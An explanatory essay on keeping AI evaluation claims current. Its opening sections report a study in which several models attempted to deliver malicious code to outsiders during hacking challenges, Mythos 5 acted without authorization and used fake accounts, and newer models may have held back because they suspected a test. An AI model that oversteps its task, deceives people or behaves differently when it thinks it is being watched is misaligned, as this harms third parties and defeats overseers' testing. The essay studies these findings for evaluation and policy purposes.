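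### What changed between models

The replay started in the middle of an attack. To find out how often models would begin one, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran each several times with eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. It also lists the main reason found in each model's written reasoning when it did not try.

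| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
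| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that scored zero did so for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical difficulties. GPT-5.5's good record is therefore partly due to limited ability, and more capable successors could lose it. OpenAI's next two models in the table did worse, at 7% and 32%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, however, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It may behave differently on a real network.

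Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, perhaps because Anthropic trained them to behave better, or perhaps because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

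A simple calculation shows how much test awareness would have to explain:

attack rate = (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of runs in which the model holds back because it suspects a test, and u is how often it attacks in the remaining runs. If Mythos 5.1 attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, u would be 60%, and it would have to recognize the test and hold back in 99.5% of runs to bring the overall rate down to 0.3%. If it held back in 90% of runs, the same overall rate would mean a u of about 3%, still a large improvement on 60%.

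This suggests that at least some of the improvement is real, but it isn't conclusive. The calculation assumes that runs in which the model suspects a test are otherwise like the rest, but the model may be most suspicious when an attack would be tempting. A model can also recognize a test without writing that down. And the replay is less reassuring about Mythos 5.1, which rarely began an attack but often continued one already under way.

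Anthropic's audits also examine a model's internal activity, so they provide some evidence about suspicion the model doesn't write down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts and 43% of Mythos 5.2's. If 35% also applied to AISI's scenarios, awareness would explain only a small part of the drop. But those scenarios may be much easier to recognize as tests. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for reporting how common this awareness is without estimating how much it changes behavior, since that estimate is needed to choose between the two readings.

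Anthropic published its assessment of the July incident on the same day as AISI's. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorized actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the two analyses, reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model and its successors much better behaved. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Unlike AISI, it knows how the models were trained, but it also has an interest in that explanation. METR is carrying out an independent review.

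### Testing conduct again

When testers find that a model does not do something, they have to check again on every new model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, words such a finding well. It reports no confirmed instances of four specific models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants.

Even for the tested model, the number of runs limits what a clean result can show. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Opus 5.5's clean record over 300 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, or 100 attacks in 10,000 similar tasks. The real uncertainty is larger because the researchers ran the same 100 scenarios three times each. Small tests can miss even common behavior. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs in July, and at that rate a team that ran the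 challenge five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

A finding that a model does behave a certain way also needs a new test when the model changes. The July incident proved that Mythos 5 could behave this way, but it would be unfair to assume the same of Opus 5.5. New tests don't always happen before release. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released that model in September without giving it to the institute first, which it had never done before. The institute's results came out the following month, when people were already using the model.

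### How well safeguards held

Safeguard findings go out of date because defenders and attackers both improve. A developer can fix a weakness soon after a red team reports it, which makes the report too pessimistic. A clean result becomes too optimistic once someone finds a new way around the same defenses. Red teams should therefore state which model and which version of the safeguards they tested, and readers should ask how attacks and defenses have changed since the test.

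A single overall score can hide changes in opposite directions. In tests with longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled the subject of biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A company that relied on Opus 5's results would overestimate the first risk and underestimate the other two.

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, even safeguards that test well offer little protection, because users can remove them from their own copies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block help with hacking in a joint British and American test. Safeguards on a closed model keep attackers from using a dangerous ability only until an open model has it too. UK AISI estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models in hacking ability by 6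 to 10 months, and it has since found a shorter delay.

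## Writing an analysis that stays useful

Red-team reports, risk assessments and job forecasts all go out of date, but their authors can help later readers work out which parts still hold. Six steps cover most cases:

1. Name the model, the test dates and the settings.
2. Write the results in the past tense.
3. Make the conclusion depend on a level of capability, not on a calendar year.
4. Give the result for no growth, for growth at the current trend and for faster growth.
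5. Name the observation that would overturn the conclusion.
6. Set a review date, and say who will rerun which tests.

The first two steps often fit in one sentence. For example, "Language models misread discharge letters" could become "GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort and without tools, misread 12% of 400 discharge letters in May 2026" (the figures are invented). The second version stays true whatever later models can do.

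The third step separates two claims that forecasts tend to combine. "Hospitals will still need clerks to check every letter in 2030" depends on how accurate a model must be before full checking stops being worthwhile, and on when models will be that accurate. The timing is usually much less certain. If the author writes that full checking is worthwhile as long as models misread more than 2% of letters, a reader who expects faster progress can still use the analysis. The three growth paths in the fourth step show when models might reach the 2% flip point.

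The observation in the fifth step has to be one that a person could make. "When AI becomes reliable" is too vague, but "no more than 2% errors on 400 new letters, checked by two clerks" is specific enough. Even then, 8 errors in 400 letters are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 4%, so a hospital might want a larger sample before it acts.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that researchers rerunning a test can often reuse its task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the model changes materially. A revised prompt or a new kind of request can also require new evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, has a field for events that should make people reconsider a test, such as saturation, and another for what to do when one occurs.

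### Model age and claim currency

Some conclusions in a paper go out of date much sooner than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes model age from claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion is still supported after the models and tools around it have changed. A 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence about the system it tested, while a 20-day-old one can mislead if its authors draw conclusions about AI in general.

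Iacono audited 40 studies that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old, ranging from 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, but in three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Thirty-five of the 40 included a model family that already had a newer version. Seven gave the exact version tested, and three repeated some of their tests on a successor.

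Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover many fields and coded them alone, so these counts don't show how common the problems are. Iacono's main contribution is a way to sort claims by how soon they may need rechecking.

| Type of claim | Examples | Sensitivity to new models | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, or what AI "cannot" do | High after a major new model or a change of harness | Date the claim, list newer models when the journal accepts the paper, and retest if the conclusion may change |
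| Behavior of a deployed system | Refusals, speed, cost | High when the product or its rules change | Report the full setup and name the changes that would require a new test |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of mistake, effects of prompts | Variable, since a pattern can persist when the score changes | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption | Often lower, but still tied to the model | Record the model and ask whether the effect depends on its capability |

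One paper can contain several types of finding. METR's finding that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down belongs near the top of the table, while its finding that the programmers misjudged the effect belongs in the last row.

Iacono proposes six reporting practices. Authors first state what type of claim they are making and publish "Model Facts" such as the exact version, dates, prompts, tools and reasoning effort. When a journal accepts the paper, they add a short note on newer models and the conclusions these might affect. If an important claim is likely to change, they rerun a small set of cases, chosen in advance, on a newer model. They publish the new results as a dated addition and leave the original analysis unchanged. Finally, they set a date or event for the next review and describe their findings as results from a particular date.

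The small rerun is the most useful of these and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose researchers retest only the 50 cases that the old model failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so even the old model would pass a few on a second attempt, and a new model of equal ability would seem better. Running both models on those cases avoids this, if the old one is still available. The result still can't replace the original overall score, because the researchers chose unusually hard cases.

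Iacono acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework, so it isn't known whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same row, or whether small reruns predict the results of full ones. Iacono applied the practices to the audit itself, which took two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and set a review for July 2027 at the latest. This shows that an author can follow the practices, but the audit was an easy case because its findings depend on publication records, not on what any model can do.

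### VERSIO-AI and medical reporting standards

VERSIO-AI, a checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers what authors should disclose when they first publish. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

- Identification covers the exact model version, the provider and the test dates.
- Context covers the model's tier, the scope of the claim and any comparison with people or other systems.
- Configuration covers reasoning mode and effort, tools, surrounding software and prompts.
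- Interpretation covers sampling settings, the number of runs and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

At a minimum, an analysis should state the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether reasoning was on. Scope means whether the claim is about the frontier, a system in practical use, or one tier of models. A paper on GPT-5.4 mini would not meet the scope requirement if it drew conclusions about the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that stating all three takes about two sentences, and they want journals to reject papers without them before peer review.

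They have not settled on the minimum, however. A separate specification of the same checklist bases rejection on whether a paper reports the version and the test dates. Journals could require all four items, since a date adds only a few words and lets readers work out which other models were available at the time.

Medicine has several reporting standards for AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy and TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, none of them covers the most common kind of capability study, in which researchers give an existing model a set of tasks and report its score. VERSIO-AI would cover these studies and add details such as reasoning mode and tools to the other standards.

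Another checklist won't help much if journals don't enforce it. CONSORT-AI already asks for the algorithm version, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found details that could identify the version in only half of 58 randomized trials, versus 83% of studies that compared models. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the methods section.

### Studies designed for updating

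Better reporting shows how old the evidence is but doesn't make it newer. Faster peer review would help only a little. Gabashvili found that 80.6% of the articles published after their newest model had a successor were already behind when the journal received them. Gabashvili therefore suggests releasing results earlier and updating them in numbered versions.

Clinical trials are the hardest to update because they take so long. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable part. For example, a trial testing whether doctors diagnose better with an approved AI assistant could switch to a newer model every six months under rules set in advance. Researchers would keep randomly assigning patients to doctors with and without the assistant, so each version would have its own comparison group.

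This design gives a less precise estimate for any one version. If 600 patients are split equally among three versions, each version has 200, and its margin of error is about 1.7 times that of the whole trial. The pooled result instead shows whether hospitals benefit from a policy of using and updating such assistants. That may be more useful to a hospital that plans to keep updating its software.

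Reviews of existing research are easier to repeat. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published code that searches the medical literature, sorts the papers and recalculates every statistic in one pass. But the code recognizes models from a fixed list of name patterns, and the researchers entered the release dates by hand. Unless someone updates the list, a later run will miss papers that name only new models. It will also overstate the age of the evidence in papers that test both old and new models.

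Some authors keep a living review, which they revise as evidence arrives. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by Imas, first reported that the gains found in individual studies had not reached national productivity statistics. In March 2026, Imas added a dated note at the top explaining that newly revised American data showed signs of such gains. The note makes the change of mind easy to follow, but the old conclusion remains in the summary further down, where the effect has "yet to clearly show up in the aggregate data". Someone who skips the note will be misinformed. An author who updates a review needs to correct the old conclusion everywhere it appears, or at least mark it as outdated.

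The *International AI Safety Report* uses separate updates instead. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In between, Bengio and colleagues published two shorter updates, one in October on capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management. Readers can cite a fixed, dated text, but anyone who finds only the first edition may miss the updates.

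### Making decisions without a single forecast

People often have to decide before newer evidence arrives. Planners in other fields have developed methods for "deep uncertainty", when experts can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes one that uses computers to test plans against a very large number of possible futures, to find out when each plan fails without first deciding which future is most likely.

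Suppose a city needs translators for five years. A five-year contract costs $1 million a year and cannot be ended early. A contract that renews yearly costs $1.2 million a year, but lets the city switch to AI translation with human checking, at $0.4 million a year, once the AI is accurate enough.

| When AI is accurate enough | Five-year contract | Yearly contract, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $5.0 million | $2.8 million |
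| After 2 years | $5.0 million | $3.6 million |
| After 3 years | $5.0 million | $4.4 million |
| After 4 years | $5.0 million | $5.2 million |
| Not within 5 years | $5.0 million | $6.0 million |

The five-year contract costs more whenever the AI is ready within three years. It wastes up to $2.2 million, while the yearly contract wastes at most $1 million. A city that doesn't know which row is most likely therefore has a good reason to choose the yearly contract. Under this analysis, the city should switch as soon as an AI system meets its accuracy standard. A real study would also vary prices, the number of documents and the cost of errors, and look for what the failures have in common.

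Adaptive policy pathways put more emphasis on the order of decisions. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, developed the method using a plan for managing water in the Rhine delta. They give each action a "sell-by date", the point at which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date differs between scenarios and can be approximate, such as 40 to 60 years. Planners then map what they could do next and which choices would rule out others. They monitor "signposts" and act when one reaches a set value, called a trigger.

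For the city, the signpost could be the AI's error rate on a sample of recent documents. If the accuracy standard allows 2% errors and the city needs six months to change its procedures, it might set the trigger at 3% and start preparing when the rate falls to that level. The map would also show that signing the five-year contract rules out switching to AI early.

There is limited evidence that such plans work better than ordinary ones. Haasnoot and colleagues demonstrated the method on the delta, but they repeat an older warning that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. AI also changes much faster than sea level. If a model can go from useless to adequate between two budget meetings, planners need earlier triggers or responses prepared in advance.

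AI policy has a similar idea, the "if-then commitment". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, or delay release or development until they are. The capability is called a tripwire. The report's main example is a model that could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A substantial chance might mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months.

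If a model reaches this tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined attacker from getting such help. The developer must also store the model's parameters where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers use easier tests and act when the results suggest that the tripwire is near.

People who disagree about timing can still agree on such a rule, because those who doubt the capability will ever arrive expect the rule to require little more than tests. Voluntary commitments are weak because companies can change them, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its promise to pause. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the method works poorly where harm builds up through many small incidents. Job losses may build up this way, so a trigger for labor policy should probably include hiring data as well as model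 scores.

### Rewriting a claim about customer-support jobs

Consider this invented claim:

> AI makes customer-support agents 15% more productive, so companies will need at most 13% fewer of them in 2030.

The arithmetic is right, because 1 / 1.15 is about 0.87. The 15% comes from a study of 5,172 agents at a large software company. As Imas summarizes it, an AI assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14% to 15% on average, and by 30% to 35% for less experienced agents. But the assistant was built on GPT-3 and only suggested replies for human agents to use. The claim therefore assumes that AI will help as much in 2030 as that assistant did, and that it will never handle a customer alone.

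To rewrite the claim, an analyst first needs a current measurement. Suppose a company with 1,000 customer service agents and no AI tests a leading model on 500 past contacts in December 2026, and the model resolves 60% without help. A contact counts as resolved only if the answer was correct and would have left the customer no reason to call again. The company's rules allow AI to handle a quarter of all contacts. Managers would raise that limit to 60% once the model resolves at least 80% of the test sample.

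The number of agents the company needs is then

agents = 1,000 × v × (1 − a × s) / 1.15

where v is the volume of contacts compared with today, a is the share that goes to AI first, and s is the share of those that it resolves. People handle everything else, and the formula gives them the 15% gain from the study.

The growth paths can use the estimate by Mertens and colleagues that failure rates on text-based work halve every 2.4 to 3.2 years. The table uses a halving time of 2.8 years for the trend and 1.4 years for faster growth, and keeps the volume of contacts constant. Support work may not follow the same trend as the tasks in their study, which is a good reason to test again.

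| Growth in capability | Resolved in December 2028 | Reaches 80% | Agents needed in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Never | About 740 |
| Current trend | 76% | Late 2029 | About 700 |
| Twice as fast | 85% | Spring 2028 | About 430 |

The first two rows are close together, but the third is far lower, mostly because managers gave the model more work once it passed 80%. If they gave it the wider range of work at 75% instead, the company would need only about 470 agents in the trend row. The analyst should therefore watch the company's rules as well as the model's score.

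Two other inputs could change the result. With 25% more contacts, the three figures would rise to about 925, 880 and 530. If the assistant gave people no gain on the harder contacts that remain, the figures would be 850, 810 and 490. That lack of gain is plausible, because the most skilled agents in the original study gained little.

The rewritten claim could read:

> In December 2026, [model and version], with [settings], resolved 60% of 500 past contacts at this company. As long as that share stays below 80%, the company will need about 700 to 740 agents for every 1,000 it has now, if contact volume and its rules for using AI do not change. At 80%, managers plan to give AI more contacts, and the company would need about 450. If current trends continue, models will reach 80% in late 2029, or in spring 2028 if progress is twice as fast. The data team will test the best available model on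 500 recent contacts every six months, starting in June 2027.

This version is much longer than the original and covers one company instead of all of them. A forecast for the whole occupation would need measurements from many companies and would have to allow for new companies that start with AI and employ few agents.

The 80% figure is the main trigger, but waiting for it would leave no time to prepare. Suppose retraining agents for other jobs takes six months. A model could pass 80% just after a test, and the company would not find out until the next test six months later. The first warning should therefore come a year before the model reaches 80%. At the faster rate, that is when it resolves about 67%.

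If progress follows the slower trend, the warning will come about two years before 80%, a year earlier than the company needs it. The company's response at 67% should therefore be easy to reverse, such as offering retraining and filling vacancies with temporary contracts. Layoffs should wait for the second trigger. Even then, a measured 80% on 500 contacts has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the company should repeat the test before laying anyone off.

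### Costs and failures

The most obvious drawback is length. Any paper has room for two sentences on the model and its settings, but covering three growth paths can triple the results an author has to report, and repeated tests cost money. Iacono suggests spending more effort on claims that are important and likely to change. A study of how one chatbot phrased its apologies in 2025 may need only a date, while a forecast that a government will use to plan job training deserves the full procedure.

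People quoting the work can also leave out long conditions. The author can make this less likely by putting the most important condition in the abstract, in the same sentence as the result.

Empty hedging is a worse problem because it looks careful. "These findings may change as AI improves" is compatible with any future, so it doesn't help readers. A simple check is to ask what result would prove the sentence wrong. The rewritten claim passes because the company could find that it needs only 400 agents even though the model still resolves 60% of contacts.

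Scenario tables can allow the same evasion. An author who lists three growth paths without saying how likely each one is can claim to have been right whatever happens. Rough probabilities prevent this. For the support company, an analyst might give the three rows probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. These imply an average of about 630 agents, but the analyst shouldn't report that number alone, since it is far from the result in every row.

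Triggers fail when nobody checks them, and people can get used to warning signs. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that conditions people might have set in 2020 for a pause, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, have since been met or nearly met. Nobody had made those commitments, so no company broke a promise, and critics can say the conditions were chosen with hindsight. That ambiguity is a reason to write conditions down in advance.

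A written trigger still needs a date, a budget and a person, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on the answer, as the support team manager's does. The analysis should also say what happens if nobody runs the test. For instance, the support company could decide that its staffing forecast expires in December 2027 if nobody has repeated the test by then, and that it won't sign a contract longer than a year until someone does.
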